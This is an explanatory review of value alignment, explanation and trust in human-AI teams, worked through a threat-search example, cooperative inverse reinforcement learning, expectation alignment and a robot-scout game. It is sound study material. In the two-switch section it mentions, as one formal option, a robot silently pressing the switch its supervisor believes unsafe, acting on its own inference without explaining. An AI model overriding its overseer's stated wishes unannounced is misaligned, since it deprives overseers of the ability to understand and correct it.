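# Explanation and Trust in Value Alignment for Human-AI Teams

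## What alignment, explanation and trust mean in a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and an AI system that depend on each other to reach a common result. Clinicians form such teams with diagnostic systems, pilots with autonomous aircraft, and programmers with coding agents. Value alignment means that the AI system's goals match what the people it serves care about. Researchers who discuss how to achieve alignment also discuss explanation and trust. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the system did or proposes something. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake.

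Research on trust in machines is decades older than research on value alignment, which began in earnest around 2015, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026). The two fields developed largely separately. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier alignment researchers assumed that matching a robot's values to a person's would help the team, and did not analyze the person's trust.

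### A team, or a person with a tool

Researchers have not agreed on when an AI system counts as a teammate rather than a tool. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the recent literature, found that hardly anyone defined human-AI teaming, and proposed a definition. In it, people and at least partly autonomous AI systems bring complementary abilities to a common goal, work interdependently and change roles as the job requires. The definition also requires trust and shared mental models. A mental model is a person's beliefs about what the AI system can do, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next.

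Interdependence is the main difference between a tool and a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines on which a pilot's life depends. An autopilot, however sophisticated, is a tool. It does a fixed, predictable job that the pilot can easily check, so pilots treat it as one of the plane's controls. An autonomous drone flying as wingman can become a teammate, because it makes its own decisions and the pilot has to give up control and count on it for the whole mission.

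In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) find the usual definitions too abstract to apply to a real case. Besides interdependence, they point to life span, meaning that people form a team on purpose and expect it to last beyond one exchange. They sorted 53 experimental papers by how the team worked, including who depended on whom, who led and whether the members could swap roles. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI system advised one person, who then made the decision, often about how to classify a picture. In another four studies, a person and an AI system played the same role side by side, as in the car-football video game *Rocket League*. All of these are called "human-AI teams", but a lesson about sharing leadership in a video game is of little use where the person always decides, so it helps to know which kind of team produced a result.

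Ten researchers argued in November 2026 that a system can be both tool and teammate. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre two of them belong to, separates the questions of what a system does, what role it ought to have and how people experience it. An assistant may do a colleague's work, and feel like a colleague, without being able to take on a colleague's legal or ethical responsibility.

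Neither label makes people and AI work well together. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Gains were more likely when people could rely on the AI appropriately. Berretta and colleagues report that the US National Academies set four conditions for a team to benefit. The person has to understand and anticipate the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its output, and be able to control it. Explanation is relevant to the first condition, and trust is the second.

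### A search for threats

A task from Bhat and colleagues serves as an example throughout. A person searches a series of sites in a town, any of which may hold a threat. Before the person enters each site, a drone scans it to give an AI system an estimate of the danger, and the AI recommends whether to send for an armoured robot. The robot protects the searcher completely but takes time to deploy. Going in without it is quicker, but the searcher may get hurt. The searcher decides whether to follow the recommendation. The team wants to keep the searcher unharmed and finish quickly, but at many sites it cannot do both.

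### Values, goals and reward functions

McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for the thing an AI system should align with. They propose three levels. Values are the most general, such as the searcher's concern for staying alive and for the people waiting on the mission. Goals apply those values to a particular context, which here means clearing the sites with little injury and little delay. Preferences are priorities between options, such as waiting for the armoured robot at this site, or between the goals themselves. Each step from values to preferences loses information, so someone who inspects a system's goals may not see which values led to them, and a preference at one site shows even less.

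The same review separates two problems. Normative alignment is deciding which values the system should follow, such as the searcher's own or those of a commander who wants the town cleared by noon. Technical alignment is getting the system to follow them. McKinlay and colleagues found far more work on technical alignment.

Most of that work represents what someone is trying to achieve with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Bhat and colleagues give the searcher and the AI a reward function of the same form:

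reward = − (health weight × health loss) − (time weight × time loss)

The two reward weights set how much each goal counts relative to the other, and they add up to 1. In the simulated version of the task, meeting a threat without protection takes away 10 points of health, and deploying the armoured robot takes away 10 points of time.

At a site with a 70 per cent chance of a threat, a searcher who weighs health and time equally, at 0.5 each, loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 points by deploying the armoured robot. Going in without it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 × 0.7 = 3.5 points, so this searcher should go straight in. A searcher who weighs health at 0.8 and time at 0.2 loses 2 points by deploying the robot and an expected 5.6 by going in without it, so this one should wait. Both have read the same scan and neither has made a mistake, but they should act differently because their weights differ.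 If the AI scores outcomes with a health weight of 0.8 and works with the first searcher, its advice will be wrong for that person however good its sensors are. Misalignment, in this narrow sense, is a difference between the AI's weights and the person's.

People rarely know their own weights as numbers, so researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function from their choices. The method assumes that people tend to choose options that score well by their own reward function. If the searcher refuses the armoured robot at the 70 per cent site, the arithmetic above suggests a health weight below about 0.59. A single refusal is weak evidence, because the searcher may have chosen carelessly or may not have believed the AI. Bhat and colleagues therefore include the searcher's trust in the calculation, so that a refusal from someone who distrusts the AI is not attributed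 to their priorities alone.

Reward functions have a more basic weakness that better inference does not fix. McKinlay and colleagues report that these functions often miss what people want because developers leave out nuances that nobody thought to write down. The reward function above has no term for injury to a bystander, so an AI could match the searcher's two weights exactly and still recommend something the searcher would find appalling.

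### Explanation, transparency and justification

Transparency means that information about how a system works is available, whether or not anyone explains it. For example, a developer can publish a model's code without helping users understand the model. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a philosophical article mainly about military AI, Wood (2026) describes explainable AI as an attempt to get a functional equivalent of transparency when transparency itself isn't achievable. Wood warns that a system that comes with explanations can still be as opaque as one without them.

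The content of an explanation matters as much as its presence. Suppose the AI recommends the armoured robot and explains that the scan shows a 60 per cent chance of a threat. The figure is correct, and for anyone with a health weight above about 0.63 it is a good reason to deploy the robot. But if the AI's own health weight is 0.95, it would recommend the robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds about 5 per cent, so it would have given the same advice after a nearly clean scan.

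The sentence about the scan is then a justification, a reason why the decision is correct, whether or not that reason caused it. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the behaviour, so here it would have to include the weight. A searcher who has heard only about the scan will wrongly expect the AI to favour speed at the next site, where the reading drops to 10 per cent.

Justifications still help the searcher judge whether to deploy at this site, which may be all that matters at that moment, but they do much less to improve the searcher's mental model of the AI.

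### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trustworthiness is a property of the AI system, the degree to which it deserves a person's dependence in a given situation. Trust and reliance belong to the person, and reliance is what the person does, such as accepting, checking or overriding the system's output. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from psychology, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. Other researchers, including Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), describe trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is a step closer to action.

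Trust and reliance can diverge. A searcher who trusts the AI may still reject its recommendation to use the armoured robot because the mission has run out of time. Another who doubts the AI may follow its recommendation because the workload leaves no time to check it. An experiment that only counts accepted recommendations measures reliance, so researchers need another way to measure trust.

Lee and See, building on earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Both cause problems in practice. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This is an example of overreliance,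 which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how much the AI system deserves in the situation at hand. Suppose the drone's scanner reads open yards well and cellars badly, but the searcher trusts both readings equally, at a moderate level. The searcher's trust is about right on average, but too low in yards and too high in cellars. It lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust follows differences in capability.

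Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman distinguish performance trust, the belief that an agent is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. Their *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes how they turned this idea into a short questionnaire about trust in humans, robots and even animals. The version in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) has sixteen items, four each for capable, reliable, sincere and ethical, which the developers selected from an original 62. A later version has five dimensions and lists "transparent" under moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) reproduces that version, which groups "transparent" with "genuine", "sincere" and "candid", so the word describes an honest character and has little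 to do with access to a system's workings.

Wood shows how far the two kinds of trust can diverge. One targeting system may reliably find and hit enemy vehicles but take no account of civilians nearby, while another may strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. We can't sensibly rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness.

In the search task, performance trust concerns whether the AI's threat estimates are accurate. Moral trust concerns, among other things, whether the AI gives the searcher's safety the right weight. The searcher can check the estimates by counting hits and misses. The weights are harder to infer from outcomes because, when the AI advises caution and the site turns out to be empty, the searcher can't tell whether the advice came from a bad scan or a high weight on health.

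### Agents that work without approval

The searcher decides at every site, but a coding agent may write, run and revise a program for hours before anyone looks at it, settling many small trade-offs along the way. Chen and colleagues argue that the usual alignment methods suit this poorly, because they train a model on people's judgements of single outputs and treat preferences as fixed. In their example, what a developer wants from an assistant changes with trust. The developer at first accepts its suggestions in order to move fast, wants explanations and checks the results after some wrong ones, then relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. An output that pleases the developer now can also do damage later if it encourages overreliance, and a request for clarification may lead to better code even if it is unwelcome at the time.

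With fewer approvals, the AI also has fewer choices from which to infer anyone's reward weights, and people have fewer chances to notice that the weights are wrong. The team then depends more on the trust people placed in the system beforehand. Lee and See describe trust as replacing supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, so misplaced trust in a long-running agent can go uncorrected for as long as the agent runs.

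Researchers disagree about whether an AI teammate is aligned once it pursues the right things, or only when its teammates can also understand it and rely on it correctly. Bhat and colleagues treat alignment as a match between reward weights, which could be perfect even if the person understood nothing about the AI. McKinlay and colleagues define it as an ongoing process between people and AI agents that has to manage the cognitive limits of both. Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency, because people trust one another and their dogs without seeing how those minds work.

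## Stating the alignment problem for a person and an AI working together

A designer who states the alignment problem mathematically has to decide what the person knows, what the AI knows and what counts as success. Those decisions largely determine whether explanation is useful. The AI has nothing to explain if the designer assumes that the person understands it perfectly, but if the person can be wrong about what the AI is able to do, the outcome can be bad even when the person and the AI have the same reward weights.

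### A game with one reward function

Much of the later work starts from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One is that the AI adopts the person's reward function as its own, so an AI that watched someone make coffee in the morning would end up trying to get coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the AI the fixed aim of increasing the person's reward and let it learn what that reward is.

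The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do a task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has sat on the hotplate too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe alignment as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. They write the game as a tuple, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. Its parts fit the search task from the previous section as follows.

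| Symbol | Meaning | In the search task |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Sites cleared, the searcher's health, time used |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Going in or waiting; recommending the armoured robot or not |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The chance that going in unprotected leads to an injury |
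| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Every health weight between 0 and 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | The weighted loss of health and time |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | What both players know about searchers before the mission |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a later loss counts |

The human sees θ at the start and the robot doesn't. On each turn both players see the state, act, collect the same reward and observe what the other did. The solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

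The human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without either being told to. The human's reward depends on the robot's later actions, which depend on its estimate of θ, so the human gains by acting informatively. The robot can earn its reward only by working out what the human wants. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives these incentives as the reason for the word "cooperative" in the game's name.

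Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an example about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one item.

A human with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such behaviour concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the first step is worth only 1, but the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains about four points overall.

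The lower break-even point is where 92 × (1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper one is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, the human does best by making one of each, whereas an expert working alone would do so only at exactly θ = 0.5.

The same team then simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition. The robot did better on every measure after demonstrations that an algorithm had chosen to be instructive than after efficient ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage on a cooking task, but states that such methods were still far from handling the real world.

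The game's weak point is what the human has to know about the robot. The person with θ = 0.49 gives up a little value only because they can predict how the robot will interpret one paperclip and one staple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players need nothing from the past beyond the state of the world and the robot's current estimate of θ. That makes the game much easier to solve, but the human then has to consider the robot's estimate when choosing each action. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that keeping track of this estimate may be difficult or intractable for real people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves say that programming both players with a coordinated policy is clearly infeasible.

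*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a related objection. If the players can coordinate in advance, the human might as well transmit θ in an agreed code, and then both can run an ordinary learning algorithm. For example, the searcher could signal a health weight of 0.8 with a few prearranged moves. But finding a way to communicate what people want is a large part of the alignment problem, and the game assumes that much of it is already solved.

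In this game, the human therefore does most of the explaining, by teaching the robot. The robot may ask questions or try things out under guidance. It has no reason to explain itself, because an ideal human can already calculate what it has inferred.

### When the person is wrong about the robot

The game also has only one T, so both players agree about what every action does. Real teammates often disagree. For example, someone may give a robot a job thinking it can climb a ladder when it can't. Subbarao Kambhampati, Sarath Sreedharan and Malek Mechergui built their formulations around such mistakes, using tools from research on explanation.

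In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2020) distinguishes a robot's own model of a task from the model a person attributes to it. In one example, a commander remotely directs a robot searching for injured people. They start with the same map, but the robot discovers that debris has blocked the shortest route. It can do the extra work of clearing the debris and take the route the commander expects, or go another way and tell the commander about the blockage. Kambhampati treats an explanation as a correction to the commander's mental model, and the robot looks for the smallest correction that makes its plan look right to the commander. Sending the whole updated map would also work, but the commander would have to read it.

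*Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI* (Sreedharan and Kambhampati) extended this approach to value alignment. *Human-aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) later described alignment as effectively the inverse of explanation. An explanation changes what the person expects to fit what the AI is doing, whereas alignment requires the AI to work out what the person originally expected and try to deliver it.

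Sreedharan's example is a robot making tea. If it pours cold water over the tea bag, the user needs an explanation, namely that the robot can't handle a kettle safely and will microwave the cup. If it uses cheap tea bags because it can't reach the good ones, the user has an alignment problem. The user asked only for tea and didn't mention the good bags because they were on the shelf beside the robot.

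Explanation can't always substitute for alignment. Telling a user that the good tea is out of reach removes the mismatch in expectations, but the user still gets bad tea. Sreedharan proposes a loop that uses both explanation and alignment. The person states an objective, the robot proposes and explains a plan, and the person may then revise their beliefs or the objective. In 2023 Sreedharan considered building this loop an open challenge. Alignment methods of this kind dealt only with differences in knowledge, not yet with differences in reasoning ability or vocabulary. If a robot can't tell good tea from cheap tea, even a user who asks for the good tea won't get it.

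### Goals, expectations and misspecified rewards

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, worked out the simplest case, in which the outcome of every action is certain and the person states a goal as a list of facts that should hold at the end. The stated goal, Gᴴ, is misaligned with the full, partly unspoken goal, G*, if the robot has at least one plan that achieves all of Gᴴ but not all of G*. For example, "make tea" is misaligned because the robot could make it with poor leaves.

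People leave things out partly because of what they believe about the task. Nobody specifies that tea should contain water, since no other way of making it comes to mind. Asking "Is that all you need?" is useless for the same reason, so Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot ask about particular facts, such as whether the person would mind tea made without water.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extended the idea to reward functions and uncertain outcomes. They begin with the person's expectation set, a collection of conditions on what the robot does. Each condition has the form ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is a relation such as "=" or ">", and k is a number between 0 and 1. The condition holds if the robot's frequency of visits to those states has the relation O to k. Later visits count for less in this frequency. For example, ⟨{bystander injured},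 =, 0⟩ means the robot must never injure a bystander.

The other definitions compare the person's model of the task with the robot's:

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations, according to the person's own model.
- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if, in the robot's model, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one expectation.
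- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in the robot's model. Where no such policy exists, the robot should recognize that.

Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people have numerical conditions in mind. A person also can't simply list their expectations for the AI, because the list may be enormous and people omit outcomes they think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

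A small change to the search task produces a misspecified reward. Suppose the searcher never wants to enter a site unprotected when it is more likely than not to hold a threat, and believes that the armoured robot takes 5 points of time to deploy, when it really takes 10. Both weights are set at 0.5. At a site with a 70 per cent chance of a threat, the searcher calculates a loss of 2.5 points for deploying the robot and an expected loss of 3.5 for going straight in, so the searcher expects the AI to recommend the robot. The AI uses the true deployment time, calculates a loss of 5 points for the robot, and recommends going straight in.

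The searcher and the AI have the same weights here, so they are aligned in the narrow sense of the previous section, but the AI would still send the searcher unprotected into a site that is probably dangerous. Different weights would fix this even if nobody corrected the searcher's belief. With health at 0.7 and time at 0.3, the AI would recommend the robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeded about 43 per cent, and the searcher would find those weights acceptable too.

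### Two switches and no common reward

Sometimes no reward function works in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove this with a robot that can press one of two switches, A or B. One switch takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants it to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one. The supervisor believes that A leads to the safe state, but in fact B does.

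In this setting a reward function gives a number to each action in each state. The end states allow no actions, so the supervisor has just two numbers to choose, *a* for pressing A and *b* for pressing B. The proof takes two steps:

1. In the supervisor's model, the robot has to press A. If *b* were greater than *a*, the robot would press B, which the supervisor thinks is unsafe. A human-sufficient reward function therefore needs *a* ≥ *b*. (A tie is enough only if the supervisor assumes that the robot will settle it by pressing A.)
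2. The robot's model uses the same two numbers. Whenever *a* ≥ *b*, pressing A is an optimal policy, and A really leads to the unsafe state. Every human-sufficient reward function is therefore misspecified.

To reliably send the robot to safety, a reward function must have *b* > *a*, but the supervisor would reject such a function as a mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for the supervisor's one true reward function in a case like this. They count the result against inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a person wrote as evidence of the one they meant. Unlike the reward function, the expectation carries over from one model to the other.

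The proof is sound, but it relies on attaching the reward to the switch presses. If the robot instead earned 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for being in the unsafe one, A would be the best switch in the supervisor's model and B the best in the robot's, and the supervisor's expectations would hold in both. The same approach works in any finite problem with one goal state and some forbidden states. Rewarding the goal and penalizing each forbidden state heavily enough is sufficient, as long as each model allows a policy that reaches the goal and never enters a forbidden state.

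A designer can therefore often avoid the impossibility by rewarding outcomes rather than actions, and Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states in their own benchmarks. Omissions are harder to avoid, because to penalize every forbidden state, the designer has to think of each one, including those they believe can't occur.

### Asking about outcomes

If the supervisor can only reward presses, the robot can still correct the supervisor's mental model by explaining that B is the safe switch. The supervisor then chooses *b* > *a*, and the two models agree. Alternatively, the robot can leave the supervisor's beliefs as they are and find out which outcome the supervisor expected.

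Mechergui and Sreedharan developed the second approach into an algorithm that deals with states the robot must visit or avoid. It needs the reward function that the person wrote and a model of the person's beliefs. It first calculates which policies would be optimal if those beliefs were true. The person found those policies acceptable, so the only candidates for forbidden states are those that none of the policies visit, and the only candidates for required states are those that all of them visit.

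The robot then uses its own model to look for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it finds one, it can act without asking. Otherwise it asks about the states that prevent such a policy ("Do I need to avoid this?"), updates the lists and tries again. It stops when it finds a suitable policy or determines that none exists.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12. In one, the robot could use a moving walkway that the person didn't know about. In others, the person was wrong about obstacles or doors. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 in a small four-room grid to about 14 in the 11-by-11 walkway grid, and the algorithm took under four minutes on average in the slowest setting. A simplified version of inverse reward design took less than a second but broke between 0.9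 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the setting. Another method that asks questions failed to solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

The algorithm is guaranteed to produce a policy that breaks no expectations, but only if the model of the person's beliefs is right and the answers to its questions are correct. In these tests, the researchers supplied the belief model, and the program looked up each answer in the true list of goals and forbidden states instead of asking a person.

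The earlier algorithm for goal alignment had uneven results. On 13 of 25 standard planning problems it needed no questions, because the robot could achieve everything the person's suggested plan would have. It helped little in block-stacking problems, where in one case it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7 questions. In one planetary rover problem it asked about 29 out of a possible 55 before the robot could start work, enough that a person might prefer to do the job alone.

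### How much this supports explanation

The query algorithm solves the two-switch example without explaining anything or asking a question, so the two-switch theorem does not prove that an AI has to explain itself. The supervisor's reward function favours A, and the supervisor believes that A leads to safety, so the algorithm lists the safe state as possibly required and the unsafe state as possibly forbidden. The robot can satisfy both conditions by pressing B, as long as it knows that the supervisor has confused the two switches.

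The theorem therefore supports modelling what people believe about the AI. An AI can use such a model to explain, to ask questions or to act silently on what it infers, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these.

Without an explanation, a supervisor who sees the robot reach for B will think that it is about to do something dangerous and may stop it. If nobody corrects this belief, the supervisor will repeat the mistake in the next reward function they write, which may be for a machine that has no model of their beliefs. An explanation can also expose an error in the robot's model of the supervisor. If the robot says that the supervisor seems to have confused the switches, but the supervisor has just rewired them, the supervisor can say so.

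Questions and explanations also overlap more in practice than in the formal definitions. In the mathematics, a question only gives the robot information about the person, but a real person would also learn about the robot. If a robot asks whether you would mind tea made without water, you learn that it may be planning to make it that way, and you might look more closely at its other plans.

### Reporting what the AI has learned

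People can also be wrong about what the AI has inferred about them. The searcher may know exactly how long the armoured robot takes to deploy but not know that the AI has inferred a health weight of 0.95. Sanneman and Shah address the tracking problem in the cooperative game by having the AI report its current understanding of the reward function, so that the person can see the gaps and teach accordingly.

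This idea became Sanneman and Shah's *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023). In a doctoral thesis of the same name, Sanneman (2023) defines it as a two-way process of communication and inference. The AI infers the person's goals through interaction and gives the person direct, explicit feedback about what it has learned. The next section describes an experiment that tried this exchange with people and a team of robot scouts.

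Sanneman's experiments suggest that direct and complete information about the reward function also increases workload, so a complete explanation isn't always the best one. Explanations that combined details into broader concepts were promising when the concepts suited the task and the user.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example of an error that such a report can reveal. A self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, but the recordings never show a dog on its own. The car may learn to stop for pedestrians or dogs, as its designers intended, or only for pedestrians with dogs. Both rules fit the recordings equally well, but a car that learned the second might not stop for a stray dog.

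In their method, the car explains its reward for a familiar scene, such as a person with two dogs. It reports a weight of 0.5 on the combination of pedestrian and dogs but only 0.15 on dogs. A critic, either a person or a program, rejects this explanation, and the car offers one based on another reward function that fits the data. The critic can spot the mistake without imagining a dog alone in the road.

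Mahmud and colleagues report that a single correct explanation from the critic is enough to recover the intended reward function if that function is linear. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the explanation already contains what the AI was supposed to learn. The explanation is the gradient of the reward, meaning how much the reward changes with each feature, and the gradient of a linear function is its list of weights.

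It is easier to say which of two explanations is better. Each comparison between two randomly generated explanations removes about half of the remaining ambiguity, so removing x per cent takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons. Four are enough to remove 90 per cent, and seven to remove 99 per cent. This assumes the critic ranks the explanations correctly, which again requires someone who recognizes their own priorities in a set of numbers.

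### The formulations compared

All four formulations treat the person's goals as fixed during the task. Coadaptive value alignment, covered in the section on trust, allows those goals to change in response to the AI.

| Formulation | Proposed by | What it assumes | When it counts as solved | Where explanation enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The person knows the reward function and can predict how the robot learns; both agree on what actions do | The two policies together earn the highest expected reward | The person teaches; the robot has no need to explain itself |
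| Goal alignment | Mechergui and Sreedharan | The person may be wrong about the robot; the robot knows what the person believes | The robot's plan achieves the full goal, including the unspoken part | Optional; the robot asks about particular facts |
| Expectation alignment | Mechergui and Sreedharan | As for goal alignment, with a reward function in place of a goal | The robot's policy meets every expectation, or the robot recognizes that none can | Optional; the robot can correct the person's beliefs or ask about outcomes |
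| Transparent value alignment | Sanneman and Shah | The person can understand the AI's report and correct it | The AI's reward function matches the person's | Central; the AI reports what it has learned |

### Preferences in place of values

Each formulation turns what a person cares about into something a program can score or check. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticize this habit across alignment research in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They examined 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. In 82 per cent, preferences stood in for values, while 9 per cent based values on principles. The researchers judged that 90 per cent treated values as measurable and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximization, in which the system tries to get the highest score on a single scale. Of the 94 papers, 91 per cent didn't refer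 to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

Smart and colleagues trace the habit to economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose. They cite the cooperative game as an influential example of treating alignment as reward maximization. Their concern applies to the search task. One searcher may have a health weight of 0.8 out of fear, and another because of a promise to come home. Both will make the same choice at the 70 per cent site. If the next site has a child inside, the frightened searcher may still wait for the armoured robot while the other runs in, and the AI cannot predict this difference from the weight alone.

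The percentages are less solid than the general pattern. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on training language models, so it represents research on chatbots better than research on human-AI teams. Two people rated each paper, and they agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values and about 86 per cent on whether it relied on preferences or principles. After correcting for chance agreement, the figures are 0.22 and 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This correction tends to produce low scores when most papers get the same answer. Smart and colleagues don't claim that their survey is objective.

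The criticism applies somewhat less to expectation alignment than to the cooperative game. A condition such as "never injure a bystander" can express a principle that the robot can't trade away for a faster search. But someone still has to decide which conditions to include. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the choice of values as a separate problem and take no position on which goals people should give the robot. That is reasonable when one searcher is giving instructions, but it doesn't help when the commander wants the town cleared by noon and the searcher wants to wait for the armoured robot, because each of these formulations models only one person.

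## Letting the AI learn a teammate's values while it explains its plans

In Sanneman and Shah's transparent value alignment, the AI reports the reward function it has learned. During a job, though, a teammate mostly sees plans rather than reward functions. The AI can propose a plan, explain it, and treat the teammate's acceptance or rejection as evidence about what they value. The explanation may improve the teammate's mental model of the AI and make their answers more informative.

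### The scout game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this exchange in an online game. A human commander and three robot scouts look for a safe route across a hidden map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The commander's values are four percentages, adding up to 100, that set how much each goal counts. Only the commander sees them, and the commander can't type them in or steer the scouts directly. A round goes as follows:

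1. Each scout proposes a route.
2. The scouts explain their proposals (in two of the three versions of the game).
3. The commander accepts or rejects each route.
4. The scouts update their shared estimate of the commander's percentages.
5. The scouts move. A scout whose route the commander accepted follows it as far as possible, and the others make a new plan from the updated estimate without asking again.

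The last rule stops the commander from rejecting routes until the right one comes up, which would amount to remote control.

The game involves three sets of values: the commander's true values, the scouts' estimate of them, and the commander's estimate of what the scouts believe. Suppose the commander's true weight on time is 10 per cent, the scouts believe it is 60 per cent, and the commander thinks they believe it is 20 per cent. The scouts will hurry past resources the commander wants, and the commander won't expect it. Yuan and colleagues call alignment "bidirectional" when the scouts' estimate approaches the true values and the commander's estimate approaches what the scouts believe.

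The scouts always propose the routes that look best under their current estimate of the commander's values. They could learn more from a route they were unsure about, but Yuan and colleagues expected such proposals to make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the best routes also shows the commander what the scouts have learned so far. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can tell that the estimate is wrong.

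### One update, worked through

In a simplified version of the game, the scouts consider only two profiles, "time first" and "resources first", and start by giving each a probability of 50 per cent. One scout proposes a fast route that passes some gold without stopping. Suppose a commander who puts time first accepts such a route with probability 0.8, and one who puts resources first accepts it with probability 0.3. The commander rejects it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "time first" is now

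(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22

It falls no further because even a commander who puts time first would reject one such route in five, perhaps after misreading the map.

Now suppose the scout adds that the route saves time at the cost of resources. The commander can see the trade-off and answers more consistently, accepting with probability 0.95 under "time first" and 0.05 under "resources first". After the same rejection, the probability of "time first" is

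(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

Without explanations, the scouts would need three rejections in a row to get below 5 per cent, since two would leave them at about 7.5 per cent.

This gain depends on the scouts correctly judging how consistent the commander's answers are. If the commander skipped the explanation and answered as carelessly as before, but the scouts assumed careful answers, their estimate would still drop to 5 per cent when the evidence supports a drop only to 22 per cent.

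### Literal and pragmatic meaning

The real scouts keep a single estimate of the four percentages, starting at 25 per cent each. They first take each answer literally, on the assumption that a commander tends to accept a route if the team's plans are better with it than without it:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₀)))

Here V₁ is the value of the candidate plans that include the route, V₀ is the value of those without it, and β sets how reliably the commander picks the better option. If the two values are equal, the probability is one half. After each answer, the scouts shift their percentages to make that answer more probable. For example, if the commander accepts a route towards a suspicious device, the scouts raise their estimated weight on devices and lower the other three.

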